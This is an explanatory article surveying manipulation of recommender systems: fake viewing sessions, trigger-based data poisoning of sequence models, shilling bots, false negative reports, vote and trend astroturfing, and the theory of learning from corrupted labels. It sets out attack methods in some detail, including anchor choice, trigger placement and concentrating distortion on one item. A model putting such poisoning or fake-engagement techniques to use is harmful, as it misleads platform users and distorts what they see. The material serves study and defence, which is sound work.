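Yang and colleagues tested their attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On YouTube they used one computer and a $10-a-month service that disguised its location. Their program played each video for about three minutes and ran about 2,400 fake sessions every 12 hours. They chose other videos with 500 to 10,000 views as *anchors*, the videos whose recommendation lists they wanted to enter.

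After three weeks, each of 20 target videos appeared on the lists of more than 200 anchors on average. The anchors for each target had over 600,000 views in total. These were past views, so they indicate a potential audience rather than how many people saw the recommendation. More popular anchors needed more fake sessions because the videos already on their lists shared more views with them.

The attack also worked on the other sites, with smaller effects. On Yelp, a target restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others on average. eBay seemed to give much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, so the researchers had to create ten accounts there.

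These results are nearly ten years old, but unusually, they come from live recommenders with their defences running. In a separate simulation, Yang and colleagues found that showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40 per cent, because the attacker could not identify the best anchors as accurately.

Newer systems can still learn from co-visitation. YouTube's PLUM model gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together, so enough fake sessions might make the codes of two unrelated videos more similar.

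### Matrix factorisation

The television model of Hu and colleagues uses matrix factorisation. It represents each user and each show as a list of numbers, $x_u$ and $y_i$, and predicts the user's interest in the show as $x_u^{\top} y_i$. Fake views change the target show's numbers, and the other shows that the fake accounts have watched determine the direction of the change.

Suppose each list has two numbers, one for cooking and one for football. (In a real model the numbers seldom have such clear meanings.) An attacker's accounts first watch popular cooking videos, so the model gives them the numbers (1, 0), the same as real cooking fans. Then $F$ fake accounts each watch the target once in full, while $N$ real cooking fans have never opened it. If the users' numbers stay fixed and we ignore the penalty on large numbers, then with the television model's weights (41 for a full viewing, 1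 for an unopened show) the target's cooking number $y$ minimises

$$41F(1-y)^2 + Ny^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{41F}{41F + N}$$

With 10,000 real fans and 100 fake accounts, the target's cooking number rises from 0 to 0.29. If each fake account plays the video ten times, each account's weight becomes 401 and the number rises to 0.80. About 890 of the 10,000 fans would have to watch the video once each to have the same effect. The video's football number stays at zero, so football fans see no change.

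Fake accounts that watched only the target would do little to make the model recommend it to cooking fans. An attacker therefore has to build a suitable history for each account or hijack accounts that already have one. The logarithmic weights that Hu and colleagues also tried would make repeat plays less useful to the attacker, but the first play would still count.

*IndirectAD* (2025) also uses other items to reach a chosen audience. Its fake accounts link the target to a trigger item, which connects it to those users. In offline tests on four public datasets and three recommender models, this increased the target's exposure even when only 0.05 per cent of profiles were fake. Huang, Mu and colleagues had already studied attacks on neural networks in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021).

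### Sequence models

A sequence model uses the order of a person's past choices to predict the next one. For a history $s_1, \dots, s_L$, it estimates

$$P(s_{L+1} = i \mid s_1, \dots, s_L)$$

for the available items and recommends the likeliest. A fake account contributes a whole history, and the model can learn from each step in it. The position of the target can therefore matter as much as the number of fake views.

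Genuine users can also manipulate what a recommender learns. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner on fans who reorder their playlists to promote an artist. The fans significantly increased a little-known artist's visibility while controlling as little as 0.01 per cent of the training data.

#### Fake users without a target

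In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello (2024) added fake users who weren't trying to promote any particular item. Some chose items at random, and others favoured popular items, unpopular items or one film genre. Betello trained two sequence models on film ratings and on records of places people visited in New York and Tokyo. The number of fake users ranged from 1 to 20 per cent of the real ones.

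One accuracy measure, nDCG, is higher when the item a person actually chose next appears nearer the top of the list. It changed little, and in one New York test it rose slightly. The lists themselves changed much more. On the larger film dataset, the similarity between the old and new lists was about 0.35, which means two lists of 20 films had about ten in common. On the Tokyo data, the old and new lists had almost nothing in common. Retraining may account for some of the difference, since two neural networks trained on the same data can produce different lists if they start from different random values.

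Even so, the fake users who favoured unpopular items did not make the recommender suggest those items more often. Untargeted fake activity can apparently change what people see without helping anyone in particular.

#### Fake users with a target

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) showed how much more an attacker can achieve by placing the target carefully. They trained models that generate a code for the next item, as PLUM does, and made 1 per cent of the training histories fake. In one version, each fake history consisted of random items followed by the target. In the other, a popular item (the trigger) came immediately before the target. They measured how often the target appeared in the top ten recommendations for real histories that ended with the trigger.

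| Training data | Increase with random items only | Increase with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial products on Amazon | 0.1 points | 43.3 points |
| Office products on Amazon | 0.0 points | 33.5 points |
| Short videos | 1.3 points | 9.8 points |

Suppose a shop has 10,000 products and an attacker adds 1,000 fake histories. If a random product comes before the target each time, the average product precedes it in only 0.1 fake histories, too few for the model to learn a link between any particular product and the target. If the same trigger product always comes before the target, the training data contains that pair 1,000 times. If real customers went from the trigger to various other products 500 times, the target would be the next item in two-thirds of the examples that include the trigger.

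The full AlignPoison method also queries the recommender to choose which items come before the trigger. It looks for short histories of often-recommended items after which the model already ranks the trigger highly. The method outperformed rival attacks by up to 16.3 percentage points without reducing the quality of recommendations for other histories. The attacker needs to see only the recommendations and the catalogue, not the model's internal values or other people's histories.

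The attack might be less effective on a video platform. The increase for short videos was less than a quarter of that for industrial products. Zhang and colleagues also ran their tests offline, so the fake histories did not have to get past a live platform's checks on accounts and views.

### Average accuracy and single items

An attack can succeed while the recommender's average accuracy barely changes. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, simulated this with about a million ratings from the film site MovieLens and a recommender that suggested films people with similar ratings had liked. They added 100 bots that gave 22 target films five stars and rated every other film close to its average.

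Before the attack, an average of 0.57 target items appeared in each user's top 40. Afterwards, about 11.5 did. Yet the average error in predicted ratings rose by only 0.019 on a five-point scale, and no attack tested raised it by more than 0.023. An engineer monitoring only this error could easily miss that the targets now filled more than a quarter of the top 40.

The bots were 1.3 per cent of the accounts, but each rated all 3,404 films, so they supplied a quarter of the ratings. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that a site could easily spot such accounts. They also found that films with few ratings were the easiest to promote, which puts new releases at particular risk. A recommender that compared films rather than users was much harder to manipulate. Attempts to promote the target films there raised their average from 0.24 places to at most 0.8.

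*Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as typically harder to notice and more harmful in practice than attacks on overall performance. A platform therefore has to monitor average accuracy and also check individual items for unexplained gains.

#### A limit on average distortion

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit on how much fake accounts can distort predictions on average. It applies to what they call linear recommenders. If such a recommender trains on a mixture of honest and fake accounts, the probability it gives to any set of ratings is a weighted average of two probabilities. One is what it would have learned from the honest accounts alone, $P_H$, and the other is what it would have learned from the fake ones, $P_F$. With a fraction $r$ of fake accounts,

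$$P = (1-r)P_H + rP_F \ge (1-r)P_H$$

However cleverly the attacker chooses the fake ratings, they cannot reduce the probability of a person's $n$ ratings below $1-r$ times its honest value. Taking logarithms and averaging over the $n$ predictions gives

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it would learn from honest data. The bound on distortion shrinks as a person rates more products, because the part of the mixture learned from honest data predicts that person's ratings better than the part learned from fake data, and so gains weight. For example, suppose a recommender correctly predicts 80 per cent of likes and dislikes, and then 10 per cent of its data become fake. If it makes predictions for new users only after they have rated 21 products,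 its accuracy will still be at least 75 per cent on average.

This guarantee holds even if the attackers know the algorithm and all the honest data. But it covers the average over products, and Yan and Van Roy state that it does not protect any particular product. In the same example, predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 can move by at most 0.05 on average. If the attackers concentrate all the distortion on one product, the bound allows that product's prediction to move by 0.23. A much smaller change may be enough to reorder a list, since many products have similar predicted ratings.

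Recommenders that rely on the most similar users lack even the average guarantee. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, the attacker copies every honest account and fills in the missing ratings with false ones. The copies match a new user as well as the originals do, so further ratings from that user never help the recommender exclude them. When half the accounts are fake, the error stays at about 0.24 no matter how many items the user rates.

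Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings, with fake accounts promoting half of the films. A linear algorithm and one that approaches linearity as the data grow stayed within the bound, but the third, which relies on similar users, far exceeded it. They add that earlier experiments had found principal component analysis, a method related to matrix factorisation, relatively robust.

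### Fabricated dislikes

Attackers can also send negative signals, but these don't always work as intended. When Lam and Riedl's bots gave the target films the lowest rating, the recommender that compared users showed those films up to 75 per cent less often. The recommender that compared films showed them more than four times as often as before when the bots gave random ratings to everything else, and the researchers were unsure why.

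In a co-visitation system, a view can't count against a video, so an attacker can only remove a video from a list by lifting others above it. If the target is eighth on a list of ten, the attacker must promote the videos in ninth, tenth and eleventh place. This is why Yang and colleagues needed more fake sessions to demote videos than to promote them.

#### False "Not Interested" reports

Some platforms have a "Not Interested" button, which attackers can use to send a direct negative signal. In 2025 De Toni and colleagues proposed a filter that uses these reports to keep the expected share of unwanted videos below a limit $\alpha$. The filter estimates how likely each person is to flag each video and removes videos whose likelihood is above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, it checks what share of the remaining recommendations a sample of users flagged, and lowers the cutoff until that share is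 small enough. It replaces the removed videos with ones the person has already watched without flagging.

In their 2026 paper, De Toni and colleagues examined what happens if some of the sampled users flag videos dishonestly. If $K$ of the $Q$ users do so, and they flag a fraction $\rho$ of their recommendations, the limit for honest users becomes

$$\max\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{K}{Q+1}\,\rho\right)$$

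Suppose the limit is 2 per cent, and 1 per cent of users flag everything they see. Their flags use up half of the limit, so the filter has to keep flags from honest users to about 1 per cent. The guarantee against unwanted videos still holds, and honest users see even fewer of them, but the filter also removes videos they would have liked.

A few dishonest users can have a large effect because honest reports are rare. Kuaishou's users flag about 0.002 per cent of videos. If 1 per cent of users flagged a tenth of what they saw, they would produce about 50 times as many reports as everyone else combined.

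De Toni and colleagues simulated the attack with Kuaishou data. When about 40 users, 1 per cent of the sample, flagged videos strategically, nDCG for honest users fell by up to 20 per cent, and up to 80 per cent of the videos recommended to them were ones they had already seen. In these worst cases, the attackers knew the platform's internal risk scores and flagged the videos rated safest. When only 0.2 per cent of users were attackers, nDCG fell by about 10 per cent if they had the scores, but by only about 2 per cent if they flagged the videos with the most likes.

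The attackers could not use their reports to suppress one category of video. Flagging only videos with a particular tag reduced that category's exposure no more than flagging the same number at random, because the cutoff depends on how many videos people flag, not which ones. But the researchers recalculated only the cutoff, without retraining the recommender. A ranking model also trained on "Not Interested" reports could learn to rank the flagged videos lower, so this result doesn't rule out a targeted attack.

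De Toni and colleagues propose giving each person a separate cutoff based only on their own reports, so that a dishonest user affects only their own recommendations. In the simulation, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 on its scale from 0 to 1 and almost eliminated the extra repeats. But the system then needs enough data from each person. Even if someone has never flagged a video, the formula can't guarantee a limit of 1 per cent until it has at least 99 observations from them. For new users, the researchers suggest a preset cutoff or one borrowed from friends or people with similar behaviour. Borrowing could make the system vulnerable again, since an attacker could create accounts that befriend new users or imitate their behaviour.

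## Whether bought engagement attracts real attention

Most tests of attacks on recommenders measure only whether the target appears in people's recommendations, but someone who buys views usually hopes that those people will then watch it.

### The exposure loop

Ranking systems often use popularity as a substitute for quality, which is hard to measure. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains the reasoning that good items should become popular early, and the ranking then makes them more visible. Reddit's r/popular feed ranks posts by a "hot" score that probably depends on recency, comment rate and upvotes, according to *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025). Fake upvotes move a post up the feed, where more people see it. Some of them upvote it, which moves it up further.

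Suppose each view of a video, real or fake, leads the platform to show it to $e$ more people, and a fraction $p$ of them watch. Each view then brings $R = ep$ real views, and each of those brings $R$ more. If $R$ is below 1, $F$ fake views bring a total of

$$F(R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots) = \frac{FR}{1-R}$$

real ones. With $e = 10$ and $p$ = 5 per cent, 1,000 fake views bring 1,000 real views. If only 2 per cent of people watch, they bring 250. If 10 per cent or more watch, the video keeps spreading until it runs out of new viewers, but it might have done that from its first few real views anyway. Bought views should therefore make the most difference to videos that fall just short of spreading by themselves.

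Deleting the 1,000 fake views in the 5 per cent example leaves the 1,000 real ones. Those people chose to watch, but only because the fake views had led the platform to show the video to 20,000 people. A ranking based on total views will still favour the video. A model that learns what fraction of people watch the video when they are shown it is safer, because 1,000 out of 20,000 is still 5 per cent. This works only if the platform also records who was shown the video and ignored it, and if the inflated count did not persuade people to watch.

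A post's rank can influence what people choose to read even when its visible counts do not. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular and asked which posts they would like to read. They rotated the same ten posts through different positions and hid the vote and comment counts from some participants. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that people would choose it by about 40 per cent, though few participants said position had influenced them. Hiding the counts made no significant difference, but every post had already reached a popular feed, so the counts did little to distinguish them.

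### Experiments with false popularity

A count can matter more when an item is new. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social influence bias*, using a news site similar to Reddit. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. The fake up-vote made later positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Comments with a fake down-vote received more real down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out.

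That site did not rank comments by score, so the effect came from the visible number. Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit, which does rank by score, and reported it in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. They cast one random vote on about two-thirds of 93,019 posts and left the rest alone. Four days later, they checked the scores, excluding their own vote.

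| One random vote on Reddit | Change in average final score |
|---|---|
| Up-vote on a post | +11% |
| Down-vote on a post | −5% |
| Up-vote on a comment | No significant gain |
| Down-vote on a comment | −37% |

An up-vote also made a post 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A few very high scores dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the effects on posts were clear when the researchers left out the top 1 per cent. Unlike users of the other site, Reddit's users did not correct the scores that down-votes had lowered. This may be because a down-vote moves a comment lower in the ranking, so fewer people see it and can correct its score.

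Buyers can purchase more than one vote, and *Manipulating visibility of political and apolitical threads on Reddit via score boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2019) studied manipulation on this larger scale. In other research, funded by Radio Free Asia, fake accounts easily put posts on the front page of a Reddit forum about network security, according to Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts*. The accounts had less success in the world news forum, where there were more real votes, but could still push a post's score from 70 down to 30.

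#### Does quality win in the end?

Experiments with random votes show that false popularity can grow, but not whether good items eventually overcome it. Salganik and Watts studied that second question in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), using an online music market with 48 songs by unknown bands. They let real download counts build up, then inverted them, so that later visitors saw the most popular song with the count of the least popular, the second most popular with the count of the second least popular, and so on.

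For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but because of the false counts, popularity matched the songs' appeal less closely than before and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed data from about 14,000 users of the same music market. It found that other people's downloads influenced which songs a person tried, but not whether that person downloaded a song after trying it. This supports training on what people do after starting an item, because their own experience then has more influence. The finding may not hold for votes, since Muchnik and colleagues attributed part of the effect they found to changed opinions.

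Recovery depends on how many people ignore popularity. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how people who choose the better option can gradually give others a reason to do the same. Suppose a worse video starts with a fake lead of $L$ views over a better one. A fraction $c$ of viewers choose whichever is ahead, and the rest choose the better video. The better one catches up after

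$$n = \frac{L}{1-2c}$$

real views, provided that $c$ is less than a half. If the lead is 1,000 and 40 per cent follow the leader, this takes 5,000 views, of which 2,000 go to the worse video. If half or more follow the leader, the better video never catches up. So even when quality wins, the log still holds 2,000 genuine views that the worse video gained from its fake lead.

### Fabricated Twitter trends

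Sellers in Turkey have placed slogans and advertisements on Twitter's list of trending topics. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found that many accounts tweeted the same phrase at once, surrounded by random words, and deleted the tweets within minutes. They identified more than 19,000 phrases and 108,000 accounts in data from June 2015 to September 2019. Many of the accounts seemed to belong to real people whose passwords the attackers had obtained.

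In 71 per cent of the cases with precise timing data, the attackers had deleted all their tweets before the phrase reached the trending list. The phrase still trended because Twitter's algorithm ignored deletions. This is unusually direct evidence that removing fake activity does not necessarily remove the exposure it gained.

Elmas and colleagues estimate that 95 per cent of the attacks won that exposure, although their method could miss small attacks, which were the most likely to fail. In the summer of 2019, fabricated trends made up about 47 per cent of Turkey's daily top five and 20 per cent of the global top ten. They stayed on the Turkish list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends. The longer stay is only weak evidence of public interest, because the attackers sometimes promoted the same phrase again.

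Three examples show how much the public's response varied:

- Popular users adopted a slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 election rerun, and many people retweeted them.
- A hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" caused a national controversy. Much of the attention was critical, and academic studies later treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling.
- A hashtag advertising a café attracted tweets only from the attackers' accounts.

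Real users seldom tweeted about the advertisements. A high rank therefore brought visibility, but people responded only when the subject gave them a reason to. The anti-Syrian hashtag also shows a problem for recommenders that learn from engagement, because they can count a disgusted reply as interest. The café may still have got what it paid for if people read its name and went there, but Twitter's data would not show those visits.

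*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that the same accounts took part in many attacks and usually tweeted within a minute of one another. This lockstep behaviour made the attackers fairly easy to spot once researchers looked at deleted tweets.

### The 2024 Romanian election

The best-known allegation that fake engagement won real attention concerns Romania's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round on 24 November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. Shortly after the vote, Romanian authorities sent the European Commission classified documents alleging massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified by bots. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the documents to Romanian journalists in October 2026, according to Agerpres' *TikTok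 riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026).

TikTok reported that in 2024 it removed six covert influence networks that targeted Romanian users. This is good evidence of organised manipulation on the platform, but it does not show how many real people saw Georgescu's videos because of fake engagement, or whether those videos changed their votes. A candidate with many genuine supporters could also gain views rapidly, and bots could have added to a rise that was already under way. To separate these explanations, investigators would need TikTok's records of why it showed each video to each user.

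The EU opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its alleged failure to limit interference in the election. The Digital Services Act allows a fine of up to 6 per cent of the company's global turnover. Almost two years later, Regnier said that the Commission was still requesting considerable evidence from TikTok and also using evidence from other European elections. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into platforms (Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*). *Breaking Fake News*, from the Romanian fact-checking site Veridica, also describes the result as still awaited.

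The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's feed on 6 November 2026 concerned "rabbit holes" of content that may harm users' mental health, not the allegation about Romania. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content to that user. The Romania allegation also requires that bots' interactions changed what the feed showed to other people.

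### When buying views backfires

Fake viewers can also make a video less visible if they leave early. Suppose $n$ real viewers watch an average fraction $a$ of a video, and $m$ fake viewers watch an average fraction $b$. The overall average is

$$\frac{na + mb}{n + m}$$

which is lower than $a$ whenever $b$ is. If 1,000 real viewers watch 40 per cent of the video and 1,000 bots watch 5 per cent, the average falls to 22.5 per cent. A recommender that favours videos with a high watch fraction would then show this one to fewer people. The buyer would have paid to make a good video look dull.

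The same purchase instead raises the video's score in a recommender that uses total watch time, because the bots add the equivalent of 50 complete viewings to the 400 from real viewers. If the bots watched to the end, both measures would rise, but those views should cost more to produce.

Bought followers can cause a similar problem. Suppose a platform tests each new post on some of the account's followers before showing it more widely. If 10 per cent of real followers respond and half of the followers are bots that never respond, the response rate in the test falls to 5 per cent. The posts then fail the test and don't reach new readers, even though the account looks popular to visitors.

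Bought engagement may also have no effect on recommendations. If bots open a video through a direct link, they don't change the share of people who click when the platform recommends it, and they don't affect a ranker that ignores visits from outside its own recommendations.

The popularity experiments didn't test these possibilities, because they used votes and download counts rather than bots with poor watch times. The public ignored the café's hashtag, but the attack still put it on the trends list, so it isn't an example of backfiring either. The argument that buying views backfires is plausible for rankers that use averages, but it rests mostly on how those rankers work, not on measured losses.

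Existing field data can't show how often each effect outweighs the other. Castaldo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fake or the real views came first. The NATO centre bought fake engagement and measured how long it survived, but not whether it attracted real attention.

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning several hundred new videos to receive no bought views, bought views that end early, or bought views that run to the end. The sample would need to include both videos that real people usually finish and videos that real people usually abandon. Researchers could then use platform logs to count how many real people saw and watched each video, and to check whether real views continued after the platform removed the fake ones.

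A platform could run a similar test without buying anything. For each video it suspects of having fake views, it could randomly decide whether its ranker ignores them. If the videos whose suspected fake views still count later receive more real views than the others, fake engagement is attracting an audience, and if they receive fewer, it is driving viewers away.

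## Random errors and chosen errors in behavioural labels

Recommenders have always trained on some wrong labels, because people fall asleep in front of videos and click by mistake. A recommender can tolerate many such errors if they occur at random, but far fewer can reverse a ranking if somebody chooses them.

Suppose two videos have 1,000 viewers each. Video A satisfies 600 and video B satisfies 500, and a platform ranks the videos by their share of satisfied viewers. A logging fault then flips each label with a probability of 20 per cent. About 480 of A's 600 satisfied viewers keep their label, and about 80 of its 400 dissatisfied viewers are mislabelled as satisfied, so A's expected share falls from 0.60 to 0.56. B's stays at 0.50.

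| What happens to the records | Wrong records | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Each label flips with a probability of 20% | About 400 | About 0.56 | About 0.50 |
| Someone adds satisfied viewers to B | 251 | 0.600 | 0.6003 |
| Someone adds dissatisfied viewers to A | 201 | 0.4996 | 0.500 |
| Someone flips labels of B's dissatisfied viewers | 101 | 0.600 | 0.601 |

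Random flips can put B ahead, but this becomes rarer as the number of viewers grows. It happens about one time in eight with 100 viewers per video, less than one time in 2,500 with 1,000, and practically never with 10,000.

More data do not protect A from chosen errors as they do from random ones. With 10,000 viewers per video, an attacker needs 2,501 fabricated satisfied viewers or 1,001 flips. Both numbers have grown about tenfold, but they are still about 20 and 10 per cent of B's records, respectively. A larger audience therefore helps against an attacker whose *corruption budget*, the amount of data they can fabricate or alter, is a fixed number of records, but not against one who can pay in proportion to the audience.

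### The error models

Researchers describe errors with several models, which give an adversary more and more freedom.

In *random classification noise*, every label flips independently with the same probability $\eta$, which is below one half. The logging fault fits this model.

In *item-dependent noise*, the probability varies between items. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the probability of a recorded label as

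$$(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)$$

where $p$ is its true probability and $\varepsilon_x$ is the flip rate for item $x$. Suppose a third video, C, satisfies 70 per cent of its viewers, but a fault in its format flips 40 per cent of its labels. Its recorded share is 0.54, so it ranks below A if A's labels are correct. Nobody intended this, yet more data only make the wrong order more certain.

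*Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, mixes in records of any kind. In lecture notes on robust statistics, Loh gives the formula

$$F = (1-\eta)F_0 + \eta H$$

where $F_0$ is the distribution of genuine records and $H$ is whatever the contaminating source produces. This is a good description of someone who orders fake views without seeing the platform's log. The genuine records stay as they were, and the fakes can have any watch time or history that the seller can produce.

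*Malicious noise* gives the adversary more information. In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the adversary may replace each example with probability $\eta$, so chance still decides which examples it can corrupt. The replacement can be anything, and the adversary knows the correct answer and the current state of the learning algorithm. In *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole data set and then picks the records to corrupt. A University of Washington lecture defines "strong corruption" in much the same way. The 101 chosen flips are nasty noise, because the attacker must find viewers who disliked B.

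Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that letting the adversary choose which records to corrupt makes essentially no difference to efficient algorithms that must work for every possible distribution of examples. If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the difference can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

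They also study algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding one positive and one negative label for the same case changes nothing. Choosing which records to corrupt then helps an attacker by at most a factor of about two. If the platform in the A and B example ranks videos by satisfied minus dissatisfied viewers, A scores 200 and B scores 0. To put B ahead, an attacker needs 201 fabricated viewers but only 101 flips, because each flip removes a dissatisfied viewer and adds a satisfied one.

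Blanc and colleagues also cite a recent proof that an adversary who sees the data before choosing errors is no harder to handle than one who must choose them beforehand. The proof concerns what a suitable learner can tolerate. Hiding data can still protect a particular recommender, as Yang, Gong and Cai found when they replaced exact view counts with ranges.

### Why random flips are learnable

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, consider a learner that must choose one of $N$ rules, such as "people who finish two cooking videos will like this one". If the labels were perfect, the learner could discard any rule that contradicts an example. But every rule may contradict some examples when labels are noisy, so the learner picks the rule that contradicts the fewest.

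Suppose a rule is wrong for a fraction $d$ of cases. It disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. If $\eta$ is below one half, any rule with an error of at least $e$ disagrees with at least $\eta + e(1-2\eta)$, so the correct rule has the lowest expected disagreement. Random flips multiply its lead by $1-2\eta$. In the example, this was 0.6, which reduced A's lead from 0.10 to 0.06.

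A smaller lead takes more examples to detect. To find a rule with an error below $e$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2}{e^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples. With 1,000 rules, a target error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 2,100 examples for perfect labels, 5,900 if 20 per cent of labels flip, and 53,000 if 40 per cent do. At 50 per cent, the labels contain no information.

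Angluin and Laird also show that the learner doesn't need to know the flip rate in advance, but finding the rule with the fewest contradictions can take an impractical amount of computing. The guarantee requires independent errors, so it doesn't cover a click farm, whose accounts all produce the same wrong label for the same video.

### The limit for chosen errors

Kearns and Li prove that to reach a target error of $e$, a learner needs a malicious error rate below

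$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

For a target of 10 per cent, the limit is 9.1 per cent. It applies to every algorithm, regardless of data or computing power, if the set of possible rules meets a weak condition on its variety. Angluin and Laird's learner, by contrast, could reach any accuracy with 9.1 per cent random flips if it had enough examples.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. Suppose a platform knows that cooks like a video, that football fans dislike it, and that either cyclists or gardeners like it, but not both. The log contains 1,100 satisfied viewers: 900 cooks, 100 cyclists and 100 gardeners. An adversary fabricated either the cyclists or the gardeners, but the log doesn't show which.

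If the adversary does the same with the dissatisfied viewers, the platform can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges 100 of the 1,000 genuine satisfied viewers, an error of 10 per cent. The adversary needed 100 of the 1,100 records, or 9.1 per cent. A log ten times as long with the same proportions would be just as ambiguous.

This limit applies to the worst case, and outside knowledge can help. For example, if a survey shows that gardeners hardly ever watch such videos, the platform has reason to doubt those 100 records. Kearns and Li also show that choosing a rule with nearly the fewest contradictions works if the malicious error rate is below $e/4$ and the sample is large enough. Low rates of chosen error are therefore tolerable in principle, though finding such a rule can again be impractical.

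Learning requires many more examples when the error rate is close to the limit. According to *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, the required number grows at least as fast as $e/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$, ignoring logarithms, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the limit and the actual error rate and $d$ measures the variety of the possible rules. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term.

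Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) find a related problem in the simpler task of deciding which of two hypotheses is true. The number of samples needed can be highly unstable as the share of contaminated data changes. This is awkward for platforms, which don't know how much of their data is fake. The result also covers adversaries who remove records. Someone might do this by sending bots to a rival's channel so that the platform deletes real views along with the fake ones.

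Rearranging Kearns and Li's formula shows that if an adversary controls a fraction $\eta$ of the records, no method can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$. If the adversary controls 2 per cent of the records, this limit is 2.04 per cent. An error this small can still do harm, because the adversary can concentrate it on one group or one video. In the example, every error concerns cyclists or gardeners, and the platform still judges the cooks correctly.

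#### Logs without dislikes

Views and clicks mostly record what people chose, and seldom what they would have rejected, so a learner trained on them sees mostly positive examples. Kearns and Li show that when a learner sees only positive examples, the limit of $e/(1+e)$ applies to random errors as well as chosen ones, for nearly all the sets of rules they consider.

In this setting, a random error is a positive record for something outside the person's tastes, such as an accidental play. If the log contains no dissatisfied viewers, the platform can't check whether gardeners usually dislike the video. The 100 gardeners might have played it by accident, and so might the 100 cyclists. The result assumes that the learner is given only an upper limit on the error rate.

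The limit can be much lower for more complicated rules. If a rule can require any combination of $n$ yes-or-no features, a learner with only positive examples needs the error rate in those examples to be below $e/(n-1)$, where $e$ is the target error. With 11 features and a target error of 10 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent.

Records of what people saw and ignored would supply some of the missing dislikes. Hu and colleagues' television model treats unopened shows as weak evidence of dislike, but these are a poorer substitute because the viewer may never have noticed them.

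### Means, medians and extreme values

Each viewer can add at most one to a count of satisfied viewers, but can add a very large number to total watch time. Suppose ten people watch a video for 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 minutes. The mean, the median and the *trimmed mean* are all 5. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging (here 10 per cent, or one value). An attacker then replaces the longest watch times with 1,000 minutes.

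| Records replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 104.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 203.5 | 129.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 501.8 | 502 | 502.5 |

The *breakdown point* of an average is the smallest share of records that an attacker must replace to move it as far as they like. For the mean, one record is enough in a data set of any size, because every value adds to the total. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* calls this dependence on clean data the "Achilles heel" of the ordinary average. To move a trimmed mean this far, the attacker needs more extreme values at one end than the trimming removes. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, because the middle value stays within the genuine range as long as most records are genuine.

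A high breakdown point limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the attacker replaces the four shortest watch times instead of the longest, the median rises from 5 to 7.5.

A simple check can also miss extreme values. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would catch about one in 371 values in clean, normally distributed data. The textbook section *Robust estimators* warns that outliers distort the mean and standard deviation that the rule depends on. With two fake values of 1,000 minutes, the standard deviation in the example rises to about 398. Each fake is then only two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule flags neither.

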